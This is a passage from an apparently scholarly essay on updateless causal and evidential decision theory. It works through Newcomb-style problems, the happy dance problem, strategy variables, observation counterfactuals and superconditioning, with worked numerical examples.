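The example of the smoker with the gene shows the effect. Suppose half the population has the gene, which always causes cancer, and that people smoke with probability 0.8 if they have it and 0.2 if they don't. Smoking adds 1 to utility immediately, and cancer subtracts 10 one step later. If the agent smokes, its history includes smoking when the recursion reaches the later step, so the probability of the gene is 0.8 and the expected utility is 1 − 8 = −7. If it abstains, the probability is 0.2 and the expected utility is −2. These are the same values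 as under EDT, and an agent following them would abstain.

Rule replacement gives −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining. It replaces the gene's influence on smoking with the strategy, so smoking as the strategy prescribes is no evidence of the gene, either beforehand or afterwards. Everitt and colleagues' expression for intervening on all the acts together gives the same values if it is applied from the start to the entire run of observations instead of only the next one.

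So the equivalence between strategies and acts holds for the next observation, and it extends to complete evaluations from the prior when nothing hidden influences the agent's acts. Where the two versions differ, an updateless causal theory should use the joint one. It makes little sense to evaluate a strategy by supposing that the agent adopts it, and then to treat the resulting behaviour as though the gene had produced it.

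### The smallest change to the prior

Garrabrant reached almost the same calculation in 2017 without any causal graph. He started from a probability distribution P over observations, acts and utilities, and looked for the distribution Q closest to P in which the agent is certain to perform act a after observation o. To measure closeness he used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i)),

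where i runs over the possible worlds. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, and D(P‖Q) is infinite if Q rules out a world that P allows. A strategy rules out such worlds, so Garrabrant had to approach the constraint as a limit when he used D(P‖Q), and he found that the way of approaching it mattered.

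In his two-by-two example, where each combination has probability 1/4, the agent supposes that it performs a after o.

| Divergence to minimise | Constraint | New probability of o |
|---|---|---|
| D(Q‖P) | Q(a given o) = 1 | 1/3 |
| D(P‖Q) | Q(a given o) = x, with x rising to 1 | 1/2 |
| D(P‖Q) | Q(o without a) = x, with x falling to 0 | 1/3 |

With D(Q‖P), the closest distribution spreads the probability evenly over the three remaining worlds. Its divergence is log(4/3), about 0.29. Keeping the probability of o at 1/2 would give a divergence of about 0.35, so minimizing D(Q‖P) changes the observation's probability.

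With D(P‖Q) the work is easy to follow if one writes Q as a probability m for the observation o and a probability x for the act given o. Minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the sum of P(i) · log Q(i), and the logarithm turns products into sums. The part that contains m is

P(o) · log m + (1 − P(o)) · log(1 − m),

which is largest when m = P(o), whatever the value of x. The observation therefore keeps its probability of 1/2 all the way to the limit. But if the constraint fixes the absolute probability of "o without a", the remaining three worlds share the rest in their old proportions. As that probability falls to zero, the result becomes ordinary conditioning on the material conditional, and o drops to 1/3.

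Garrabrant preferred the version that keeps the observation's probability at 1/2. He argued that D(Q‖P) has the distributions in the wrong order, because the one that is free to vary should usually come second. This argument is weak, because D(P‖Q) can produce either answer, depending on whether one constrains the probability of the act given the observation or the probability of the forbidden combination. The observation stays at 1/2 because one chooses to treat a strategy as a fact about how the agent responds to o, and that choice doesn't depend on the divergence.

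### Private Benjamin's radio message

Philosophers have argued over the same choice in a problem that Bas van Fraassen posed in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost in a swamp, thinks she is equally likely to be in the Red or the Blue army's territory and, within each, equally likely to be in the headquarters area or the second company's area. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in its headquarters area is 3/4. This seems to give her no information about which territory she is in, yet minimising D(Q‖P) lowers the probability of Red from 0.5 to about 0.467. If the message had given a probability of one, the probability of Red would have fallen to 1/3, as in Garrabrant's example.

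Bradley's requirement that the condition keep its prior probability is part of a rule called Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. The rule changes the probability of one proposition given another and keeps the relative probabilities within each resulting cell. Judy's probability for Red stays at 1/2, now split into 3/8 for headquarters and 1/8 for the second company. Douven and Romeijn showed that this rule, too, minimises a measure of distance between probability distributions. Garrabrant's preferred calculation is Adams conditioning with the new conditional probability raised to one.

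Judy's case is still disputed because a message can carry unintended information. For example, a listener might wonder why the sender mentioned Red at all. An agent comparing strategies, by contrast, has no message to interpret.

Adams conditioning and rule replacement give the same values whenever the agent's observation includes every common cause of its act and the outcome. They differ when a hidden factor influences both the act and the outcome. The simplest case is the smoker who observes nothing before deciding. With only one possible observation, "smoke, given what I observe" is just "smoke", so Adams conditioning becomes ordinary conditioning on the act and the agent abstains, as under EDT. This fits Garrabrant's aim, which was to find an updateless version of EDT. His derivation holds the observation fixed but still treats the act as evidence of its hidden causes, and only a causal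 model can remove that evidence.

### Why no event gives the same result

Holding the observation fixed requires something other than Bayesian revision. In the happy dance problem, "no money" has probability 0.5 and "money and dance" has 0.4, a ratio of 5 to 4. Conditioning multiplies the probabilities of all surviving worlds by the same number, so any two of them keep their ratio. Evaluating the strategy of dancing requires a distribution in which both worlds have probability 0.5, and conditioning on an event in this model cannot produce that distribution. Conditioning also fails for the strategy of refusing, since "no money" and "money without a dance" start at 5 to 1 and must also end up equal.

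The only event that includes every world that fits a strategy and excludes every world that doesn't is the conjunction of the strategy's material conditionals. Conditioning on that event leaves the observations with the right probabilities only if the agent's prior chance of complying is the same after each of them. In the umbrella problem, the chance of complying with "carry only if cloudy" is 0.9 under clouds and 0.6 under a clear sky. If the agent had left its umbrella behind on 90% of clear days, conditioning would have given exactly 8.45. In the happy dance problem, an agent without money has nothing to comply with, so its chance of complying there is one. The chances can then be equal only if the agent was already certain to follow the strategy.

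The proof therefore applies to worlds that record only what the agent sees, what it does and what it gets. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. A model with finer worlds can include the missing event. For dancing, the event would have to include 0.4 of the 0.5 probability of no money, to match the 0.4 for money and a dance. For refusing, it would have to include 0.1. These add up to 0.5, so the world without money could be split into one where the agent follows the dancing strategy and one where it follows the refusing strategy.

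## Adding a variable for the strategy and intervening on it

Once the worlds without money are split in this way, each world contains a record of the agent's strategy. A causal model can keep the same record in a strategy variable S, whose possible values are the agent's whole strategies. S has an arrow to the act, because the strategy and the observation together determine what the agent does. It may have arrows to other things too, such as a forecast by someone who has studied the agent. The do-operator then applies directly, and the expected utility of a strategy s is

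EU(s) = E[U | do(S = s)].

The act can still vary from world to world, but S has the same value in all of them, so setting S is an ordinary intervention that holds one variable at one value.

To intervene on S, the agent puts s into every table that has S among its parents and multiplies the entries. If S directly influences only the act, then only the action rule changes. This is the same as rule replacement, and it gives the same values as before in the umbrella and happy dance problems. If S directly influences other variables, their tables change as well. The tutoring scheme, for example, needs an arrow from the school's rule to the students' grades.

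With the terms grouped by observation, the formula becomes

EU(s) = Σₒ P(o | do(S = s)) · E[U | o, do(S = s)].

Rule replacement has the prior P(o) as its first factor. Here the strategy can change how likely the agent is to see o.

### Two versions of the variable

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops this formula under the name policy-based causal decision theory. The agent's graph must contain a node for its strategy, with an arrow to its act. For each act a, one value of the node is "be the kind of agent that in this problem does a", and given that value the agent is certain to do a. The agent sets the node to each value in turn, compares the expected utilities and performs the act whose strategy has the highest. A strategy in this sense maps decision problems to acts, and the description of a problem includes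 what the agent has observed.

MacDermott and colleagues derive the same formula more systematically. In their mechanised causal graphs, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value is the probability table that the variable follows. The mechanism of the act is the action rule, which they call the decision rule variable. For an agent with a single decision, this variable is S. Rule replacement swaps one action rule for another by editing the model. In a mechanised graph, the same swap is an intervention on a node inside the model.

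Mechanisms can also influence each other. If a predictor bases its forecasts on how the agent behaves, an arrow runs from the agent's action rule to the prediction's mechanism. Without mechanism nodes, the modeller has to explain the predictor's success by adding a separate variable for the agent's "predisposition".

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a decision problem with such a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor that has been right in 99% of its past predictions has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

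Let m be the agent's prior probability that the million is there. Intervening on the act doesn't affect the prediction, so do(A = one box) is worth 1,000,000m dollars and do(A = both) is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever m is. If S has an arrow to the prediction, intervening on the strategy does affect it. The strategy of one-boxing is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and the strategy of two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

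The two calculations differ because the change considered in the second happens early enough to affect the predictor. Updating on an observation can't explain the difference, since the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses.

Barnett discusses a reply by James Joyce, a defender of CDT. Joyce's agent believes nothing it does now will change the prediction, so it is choosing between some fixed sum and that sum plus $1,000. It may wish it had been the kind of agent that takes one box, and it would gladly have become one before the prediction, but it is now too late. Barnett answers that choosing to one-box in this problem is also choosing to have been that kind of agent.

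Much of this disagreement is about an agent already standing in front of the boxes. An updateless agent chooses its strategy before the predictor examines it. A strategy adopted early enough can cause the prediction, so even a strict causal theorist can calculate an expected utility of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, and Joyce and Barnett can agree on these figures.

That holds only if the predictor responds to the strategy, and a record of 99% accuracy doesn't show that it does. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) includes the agent's decision theory as a variable, in much the same role as S, and distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a predictor might use: factors that can influence how the agent decides, such as age, sex and education, and factors that can be effects of how it decides, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. If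 someone changed the agent's decision theory from outside, a predictor that relied only on the first kind would miss the change and might no longer be accurate.

Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate using only the agent's background. Intervening on S cuts the arrow from the background to the strategy and doesn't change the prediction. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000m and two-boxing 1,000 more, just as when the agent intervened on its act, so an updateless causal agent takes both boxes. Conditioning on S would still give 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, because the strategy remains evidence of the background. Likewise, if the smoker's gene influences the strategy, the agent smokes when it intervenes on S and abstains when it conditions on S.

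This is a problem for Barnett's own treatment of Newcomb's problem. In the thesis's version, the psychologist making the prediction may know of a gene that predetermines the choice, or may have studied the agent's childhood. Barnett nevertheless draws an arrow from the strategy to the prediction and concludes that the agent should take one box. If the psychologist only reads a gene, that arrow doesn't belong in the graph, and an agent following Barnett's theory would take both boxes.

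If the arrow from the strategy to the prediction belongs in the graph and the predictor has accuracy α, one-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000α and two-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − α). One-boxing is therefore better whenever α is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

A strategy can also leave the act to chance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning agents in a version where the predictor reads the probability x with which the agent one-boxes. It then predicts one-boxing with probability

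x(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor therefore predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with α = 0.5 just guesses. With Nozick's prizes, the expected payoff rises or falls in a straight line as x grows, so randomising never beats the better of the two definite strategies. In the experiment the best strategy switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55, and the agents consistently found it. (A threshold that high is what one would expect if the sure prize were a tenth of the large one.)

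### Seeing the money first

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box when it sees that the box is full. The agent can observe that the second box is full or empty, and can take one box or both in either case, so it has four strategies. In the table, q is the prior probability of a full box.

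| On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Value of do(S = s), in dollars | Value by rule replacement, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | both boxes | 990,010 | 999,000q + 1,000 |
| one box | one box | 990,000 | 1,000,000q |
| both boxes | both boxes | 11,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| both boxes | one box | 10,010 | 1,001,000q |

An agent that follows the first strategy finds the box full with probability 0.99 and gets the million. Otherwise it gets only the thousand, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the million only when the predictor errs, so its expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

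Rule replacement reverses this ranking. It changes what the agent does on seeing a full box but keeps the chance of a full box at q, as though the predictor were still forecasting the agent's old behavior. Taking both boxes then looks better by 1,000q. If the agent starts out equally likely to take one box or both on seeing the million, q is 0.5, and the expected utility is 500,500 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both.

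Better self-knowledge doesn't help the agent. If it knows that it chooses by rule replacement, it is certain that it will take both boxes, so q is 0.01. It then expects 11,000 and calculates that the best strategy would get it 10,990.

Demski pointed out in *The Happy Dance Problem* that changing only the conditional probabilities of the act gives the wrong answer here. He added that the probabilities of what the agent sees and does aren't enough to distinguish the two kinds of problem. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be a dancer or not, and a benefactor predicts which with 80% accuracy and pays the agent only if the prediction is "dancer". The table compares this with the original happy dance.

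| | Original | Benefactor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no money | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of money and a dance | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of money and no dance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of the strategy of dancing | 450 | 720 |
| Value of the strategy of refusing | 500 | 200 |

The first three rows match, but the best strategies are opposite. The missing information is the effect of S on the money, which someone has to supply. (Demski called adding a strategy variable "just cheating" for this reason.)

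A strategy can change what the agent is likely to see without improving anything the agent cares about. Barnett discusses a case called XOR blackmail, in which an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house has no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or if the house has termites and the agent will refuse.

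Suppose the probability of termites is 0.1 whether the agent's strategy is to pay or to refuse. An agent whose strategy is to pay receives the letter with probability 0.9, and one whose strategy is to refuse receives it with probability 0.1. The expected utility of paying is −0.1 × 1,000,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −100,900, and that of refusing is −0.1 × 1,000,000 = −100,000, so the updateless causal agent refuses. An evidential agent that has received the letter expects to lose 1,000 if it pays and 1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays.

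### Six theories in one framework

MacDermott and colleagues use the decision rule variable to classify decision theories by two choices. The first is whether a theory is updateless or "updateful", meaning that it evaluates acts given what the agent has observed. The second is whether it conditions, intervenes in a causal graph, or intervenes in a graph whose arrows represent logical consequences as well as physical effects. The last option comes from functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a causal agent as intervening on a physical fact about how its body behaves, and an FDT agent as intervening on a logical fact about how its decision function behaves.

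| Theory | Quantity the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given A, O] | one box | both boxes |
| CDT | E[U given do(A), O] | both boxes | both boxes |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(A), O], logical graph | one box | both boxes |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given S] | one box | one box |
| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(S)] | one box | one box |
| FDT | E[U given do(S)], logical graph | one box | one box |

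Here O is whatever the agent has observed, and "one box" in the last column means taking only one box when the agent sees the million. Updateless CDT and FDT agree on both problems. In the paper's examples, they differ only when the agent faces a copy of itself.

Updateless CDT differs from CDT in that it intervenes on the strategy S and doesn't condition on the agent's observation. Transparent Newcomb requires both changes. Suppose the agent intervenes on S but still conditions on seeing the million. The box is then full under every strategy, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000, taking both is worth 1,001,000, and the agent takes both. To get an expected utility of 990,010, it must also leave the observation out of the calculation, so that the strategy can affect the chance of a full box.

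In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent has no observation to condition on, yet do(S) and do(A) lead to different choices. For causal theories, this is a counterexample to MacDermott and colleagues' remark that it is hard to find a reasonable problem where choosing a strategy while conditioning on observations differs from choosing an act while conditioning on them. The remark may be true of evidential theories.

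The classification also depends on describing the predictor carefully. In some versions of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box, without specifying what the agent will see. An agent could then adopt the strategy of one-boxing only when the million is missing. Every prediction about this agent would be wrong, so the predictor could not be 99% accurate about it. This problem appears in the graph as a loop, because the prediction influences the act through what the agent sees, and the act determines which prediction would be accurate.

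Christopher Meacham, whose own theory also ranks whole strategies, forbids agents to follow strategies like this. MacDermott and colleagues instead let accurate predictions, such as a forecast of how the agent would respond to a full box, depend on the agent's decision rule. The awkward strategy is then the last of the four above. The predictor usually leaves the box empty, the agent takes it anyway, and there is no contradiction.

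### What the variable stands for

S can influence only what comes after it, so the value of a strategy depends on when S occurs. Barnett takes up a case from Soares and Benja Fallenstein that shows how much the timing can matter. A researcher has a copy of an artificial agent's original source code and could release a virus that would do $150 of damage to each of them unless the agent pays $100. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher has taken the copy, but before the researcher decides, the agent can modify itself to always refuse.

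Let p be the chance of an attack. An ordinary causal agent holds p fixed because nothing it does now can change the copy. Modifying itself is worth −150p and remaining willing to pay is worth −100p, so it doesn't modify itself. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a causal agent choosing its whole strategy would reason the same way. Barnett replies that S should stand for the original source code, from which the copy derives. A strategy of refusing then deters the researcher and costs nothing, while a strategy of paying leads to the attack and costs 100.

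Intervening on the agent's strategy is a definite operation only once someone specifies which physical thing changes. Barnett proposes that S stands for the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the decision procedure the agent uses. This may be a program file, pseudocode on a napkin that somebody later turns into a working system, or a collection of neurons.

Because the system must implement the procedure, S can't be placed arbitrarily early in the causal order. In a deterministic universe, the initial state determines the agent's strategy but doesn't implement it, so the agent has no reason to treat that state as under its control. The agent also doesn't control the programmer who wrote its code.

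The proposal is less clear about what counts as part of the system S. A gene that makes people want to smoke influences their strategies, and it might also count as part of the machinery that implements them. If S included the gene, then supposing a strategy of smoking would make the gene as probable as it is among smokers, and the agent would abstain, as under EDT. Barnett thinks the gene intuitively lies outside S but admits that the boundary in general looks "worryingly arbitrary". This is a weakness, because the treatment of the smoker is one of Barnett's reasons for intervening on strategies instead of conditioning on them.

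Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, had defended one-boxing on similar causal grounds. His "reflexive decision graphs" contain a node for the agent's decision situation, the beliefs, desires and intention that lead to its act. In Newcomb's problem, this node causes both the act and the prediction. Spohn then replaces the node with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow looks like backwards causation, but he thinks it represents the common cause he removed. Ordinary CDT recommends taking one box in the smaller graph. Barnett leaves the graph unchanged and intervenes on the strategy instead, but believes the two theories are equivalent.

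Spohn's account depends just as much on timing. He applies it to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist will pay $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that the agent intends to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and the payment doesn't depend on drinking it. If the agent decides before midnight, its decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, so deciding to drink is best. If it decides only when the glass is in front of it, the scan is over and the agent has no reason to drink.

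People facing Newcomb's problem also seem to decide in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn suggests that someone who deliberates there may discover that they were committed to one-boxing all along, just as people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. A program with a fixed decision procedure avoids the difficulty, because its code exists before anyone uses it to predict what the program will do.

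### How finely to divide strategies

The values of S are limited to strategies that depend only on what the agent observes. Spohn gives the example of having lost his glasses. The best imaginable rule would be to search the office if the glasses are in the office and the fridge if they are in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. S therefore excludes this rule, even though a model could easily assign it a high expected utility.

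A harder case concerns an agent that has forgotten what it did. Barnett constructed it from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves and calls it Greaves' Gym. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The agent can't remember whether it did, and gives it probability p. Signing up gains $50 if it preregistered and loses $50 if it didn't, so its expected value is

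50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50.

Not signing up is worth 0, so the agent should sign up only if p is above one half.

Suppose, however, that the values of S cover both decisions and that the agent always follows its strategy. "Preregister, then sign up" is worth 50, more than any alternative. An agent that picks this strategy and carries it out will sign up whatever p is, even if p is 0.1 and it should expect to lose $40.

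Barnett avoids this by letting strategies differ only in the act the agent is now deciding on. The strategy variable has two values, signing up and not signing up, and p is the same under both. The defence is that if the strategy settled whether the agent preregistered, the agent couldn't be unsure about it, so an agent that is unsure must treat the earlier act as independent of what it now controls.

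The argument shows that detailed strategies, perfect compliance and uncertainty about preregistering can't all be assumed at once, but one can keep the detailed strategies by dropping perfect compliance. If an agent whose strategy is to preregister and sign up actually preregisters with probability p, that strategy is worth 100p − 50. At p = 0.1, the agent does better with a strategy of never signing up.

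Allowing for lapses has the advantage that S keeps the same values throughout the problem. On Barnett's approach, the values change with the decision at hand, and the modeller must judge in each new graph which past events depend on the strategy. For example, last year's form doesn't depend on it, but last week's prediction in Newcomb's problem does.

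## Conditioning on what the agent would do

An agent whose model contains a record of its strategy can condition on that record instead of intervening on it. Garrabrant and Demski gave this answer to Demski's question in 2017. *The Happy Dance Problem* introduces observation counterfactuals, which are statements about what the agent's code would do on a given input, such as "on seeing money, the agent would dance". Unlike the material conditional, an observation counterfactual can be false in a world without money, because what the code would do on seeing money doesn't depend on whether any money arrives.

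The counterfactuals used here are about what the agent would do after observations it doesn't make, whereas counterfactuals in decision theory are usually about the results of acts the agent doesn't perform. They need to obey one logical rule: if the agent would dance on seeing money, and it does see money, then it dances.

### Four worlds instead of three

The original happy dance problem had a single world without money. Observation counterfactuals split it into two, one where the agent would have danced and one where it would have refused. The agent expected to dance in 80% of the worlds with money. If the money has nothing to do with the agent's disposition, the same 80% applies in the worlds without money.

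| World | Utility | Prior | Given "would dance" | Given "would refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, would dance | 900 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Money, would refuse | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No money, would dance | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No money, would refuse | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility | | 460 | 450 | 500 |

Supposing that the agent would dance removes 0.1 probability from the worlds with money and 0.1 from those without. The chance of money therefore stays at 0.5, so the agent refuses to dance. Ordinary conditioning now gives the same values as rule replacement.

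It did so only because the disposition was independent of the money, and the original prior doesn't specify whether it is. Let x be the probability that no money arrives and the agent would have danced, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Dancing is then worth 360 / (0.4 + x) and refusing is worth 100 / (0.6 − x).

| x | Value of dancing | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 166.67 |
| 0.1 | 720 | 200 |
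| 0.4 | 450 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 1,000 |

Dancing is better whenever x is below about 0.383. The second row shows the case where the benefactor pays agents predicted to dance. The material conditional gave 400 for dancing and 166.67 for refusing, the lowest value in each column. No single value of x gives both numbers, because calculating the 400 means counting every world without money as a dancing world, while calculating the 166.67 means counting those same worlds as refusing worlds.

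The agent also relies on a correlation between disposition and money in transparent Newcomb. An accurate predictor makes a full box likely in worlds where the agent would take one box on seeing it full, and unlikely in other worlds. Conditioning on the disposition to take one box therefore makes the million likely, and the agent takes one box. Garrabrant's earlier method never changes the chance of an observation. He had considered a different repair for it, in which the agent would impose its strategy on every instance of itself at once, including the one in the predictor's head, so that one instance could change what another sees. He found this unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are, whereas with observation counterfactuals it needs only the correlation.

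### Response functions

Researchers on causality had already built such statements into their models. In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a paper from 1994, Balke and Pearl (2013) give each variable a "response-function variable", which has one value for every function from the variable's causes to the variable itself. In their example, Bob's attendance at a party depends on Ann's, so his response function has four possible values: he never comes, he comes only if she does, he comes only if she doesn't, or he always comes. The values of the response functions determine everything else in the model. These values stay the same when one asks what would have happened if Ann's attendance had been different, so it makes sense to say what Bob would have done.

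For an action node whose parents are the agent's observations, the response functions are the agent's strategies. The umbrella problem has four. An observation counterfactual specifies the action that the response function gives for one observation, so a full set of them, one for each observation, specifies the whole function.

Balke and Pearl also explain why the original happy dance prior was not enough. Suppose Bob does the same as Ann 90% of the time, whether she comes to a party or stays away. Both are absent tonight, and we want to know whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If he misses parties she attends only because he is sometimes ill or busy, he would have come with probability 0.9. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, he would certainly have come, because his absence tonight proves that he isn't angry. The conditional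 probabilities are the same in both cases. In general they only set bounds on a counterfactual, as they did for the happy dance, where x ranged from 0 to 0.5. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) makes the same point about Pearl's whole method, which can usually give only bounds because the true functions are usually unknown.

The missing information does not always matter. An agent that carries its umbrella on 90% of cloudy days and 40% of clear ones could be following "carry only if cloudy" with any probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and "never carry" with any probability from 0 to 0.1. If the sky is independent of the strategy, conditioning on "carry only if cloudy" gives an expected utility of 8.45 across that range. But if "never carry" has probability zero, its conditional expected utility is undefined, whereas an agent that intervenes can still evaluate it.

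Balke and Pearl also assume independence when a model leaves out no common causes. If a hidden factor influences two variables, they connect the two response functions and specify their joint probabilities.

### Conditioning in a larger space

Splitting worlds so that a non-Bayesian revision becomes an ordinary one is a general technique, which statisticians and philosophers call superconditioning. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, worked out when it is possible. A new distribution P* can come from an old one P by conditioning in some larger space exactly when there is a constant B such that

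P*(ω) ≤ B · P(ω)

for every world ω. With finitely many worlds, this only requires that no world go from zero probability to a positive one.

The proof constructs the larger space by making two copies of every world. The first copy gets probability P*(ω) / B and the second gets the rest of P(ω). The proof then conditions on being in a first copy. In the happy dance, supposing the strategy of dancing raises the probability of money and a dance from 0.4 to 0.5, so the smallest possible B is 1.25. The first copies then get 0.4 for money with a dance and 0.4 for no money, and the second copies get 0.1 for money without a dance and 0.1 for no money. These are the four worlds of the first table, and the event "first copy" has probability 1/B = 0.8, the agent's chance of being a dancer. For the strategy of refusing, B is 5 and the event has probability 0.2.

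An agent with several strategies needs one probability space that works for all of them. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that conditioning on a set of exclusive and exhaustive events can produce a given set of new distributions only if the prior is their average, weighted by the events' probabilities. The happy dance meets this condition with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the material conditionals do not, because both of their values are below the prior's 460.

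The benefactor's case passes too, with weights of one half: 0.5 × 720 + 0.5 × 200 = 460. Both sets of values are therefore consistent with the theorem for the same prior, so an agent cannot use it to decide which is right. Huttegger describes the extra events as formal idealisations that the agent may be unable to express. An observation counterfactual gives the extra event a meaning, but someone still has to specify its joint probability with everything else. Diaconis and Zabell warn that conditioning in an enlarged space is no easier in principle than reassessing every probability from scratch, because judging the joint probability of an outcome and the new event amounts to judging the outcome's new probability. Demski similarly thought observation counterfactuals "almost as mysterious" as writing down the probabilities for each strategy by hand.

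### A gene for dancing

A commenter on *The Happy Dance Problem* suspected that observation counterfactuals would duplicate causal reasoning. The two match only if a strategy is correlated with nothing except its effects. In transparent Newcomb, the agent's disposition influences the money through the predictor. A third factor could instead influence both the disposition and the money.

Suppose half of all agents have a gene. With the gene, an agent receives money with probability 0.8 and has the disposition to dance with probability 0.9. Without it, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The gene is the only connection between the money and the disposition. Writing g for the presence or absence of the gene, the two ways of evaluating a strategy s are

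conditioning: Σ P(g | s) · E[U | g, s]

intervening: Σ P(g) · E[U | g, s],

where each sum runs over the two values of g. A disposition to dance raises the probability of the gene from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of money given that disposition is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so conditioning makes dancing worth 0.74 × 900 = 666. For refusing, the chance of money is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the value is 260. Intervening leaves the gene at 0.5 and the money at 0.5, which gives 450 for dancing and 500 for refusing. The agent dances if it conditions and refuses if it intervenes.

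Splitting the worlds by disposition no longer settles what to do. A benefactor who recognises dancers and refusers with 74% accuracy would produce the same probabilities for the four worlds, and intervening would then also give 666 and 260. The four-world table does not show whether the disposition affects the money, just as the three-world table did not show the disposition.

The case for intervening is that refusing is better whether or not the agent has the gene. With the gene, dancing is worth 720 and refusing 800. Without it, dancing is worth 180 and refusing 200. It would be strange for the agent to prefer dancing merely because nobody has told it whether it has the gene. A defender of conditioning can answer that dancers in this population leave with 666 on average and refusers with 260. But that comparison mixes agents with and without the gene, and within each group refusers do better.

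Medical researchers have to remove the same kind of correlation. Balke and Pearl consider trials in which some patients don't take the treatment they are assigned. The patients who take a drug may be the ones it would help most, so comparing takers with non-takers can overstate its benefit. To predict the result of giving everyone the drug, Balke and Pearl keep the patients' hidden characteristics at their frequencies in the whole population. The intervention formula treats the gene the same way.

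Most philosophers share this intuition about medical cases. *Egan and Agents* reports that these cases are usually taken as evidence for causal decision theory, and that they allow a more confident verdict than Newcomb's problem. But Treutlein argued in *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) that conditioning gives the correct answer when a gene takes the predictor's place, while acknowledging that Yudkowsky and Wei Dai disagreed.

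### Does the example make sense?

The gene example has a flaw that Demski had already identified in the standard smoking lesion problem, where a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer. It is unclear where the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 come from. An agent that chose its strategy by conditioning on them would dance whether or not it had the gene. If all the agents reasoned like this, their dispositions would provide no evidence about their genes.

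Conditioning and intervening give the same answer once the agent's forecast of itself is corrected. Suppose every agent conditions, and departs from its choice only through rare accidents that are equally common with and without the gene. The chance of money is then 0.5 given either disposition, so dancing is worth 450 and refusing 500. The agents therefore refuse, and their forecasts remain accurate when they do. An agent that intervenes calculates the same values even with the inaccurate forecast, because its formula doesn't use the 0.9 and 0.1.

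This supports the view that such cases are ill-posed, but intervening still has an advantage, because it does no harm when the forecast is accurate and protects the agent when it isn't. A fair test would need a hidden factor that still influences choices after everyone has reasoned correctly.

### The smoking robots

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes such a test. A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not.

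| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this except which type they are. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another part combines those beliefs with its utilities to choose an act. The first part has no access to the utilities and cannot observe the second part's calculation. A smoke-lover therefore calculates with a smoke-lover's utilities without being sure that it is one. Because of this design, the reply that a real smoker would notice the desire to smoke before acting on it does not apply to the robots.

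Robots also act at random with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, so both acts always have some frequency. Robots of the second type have no reason to smoke, and do so only at rate ε. Suppose smoke-lovers who condition smoke at rate kε. With equal numbers of each type, the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover, given that it smokes, is

r = k / (k + 1).

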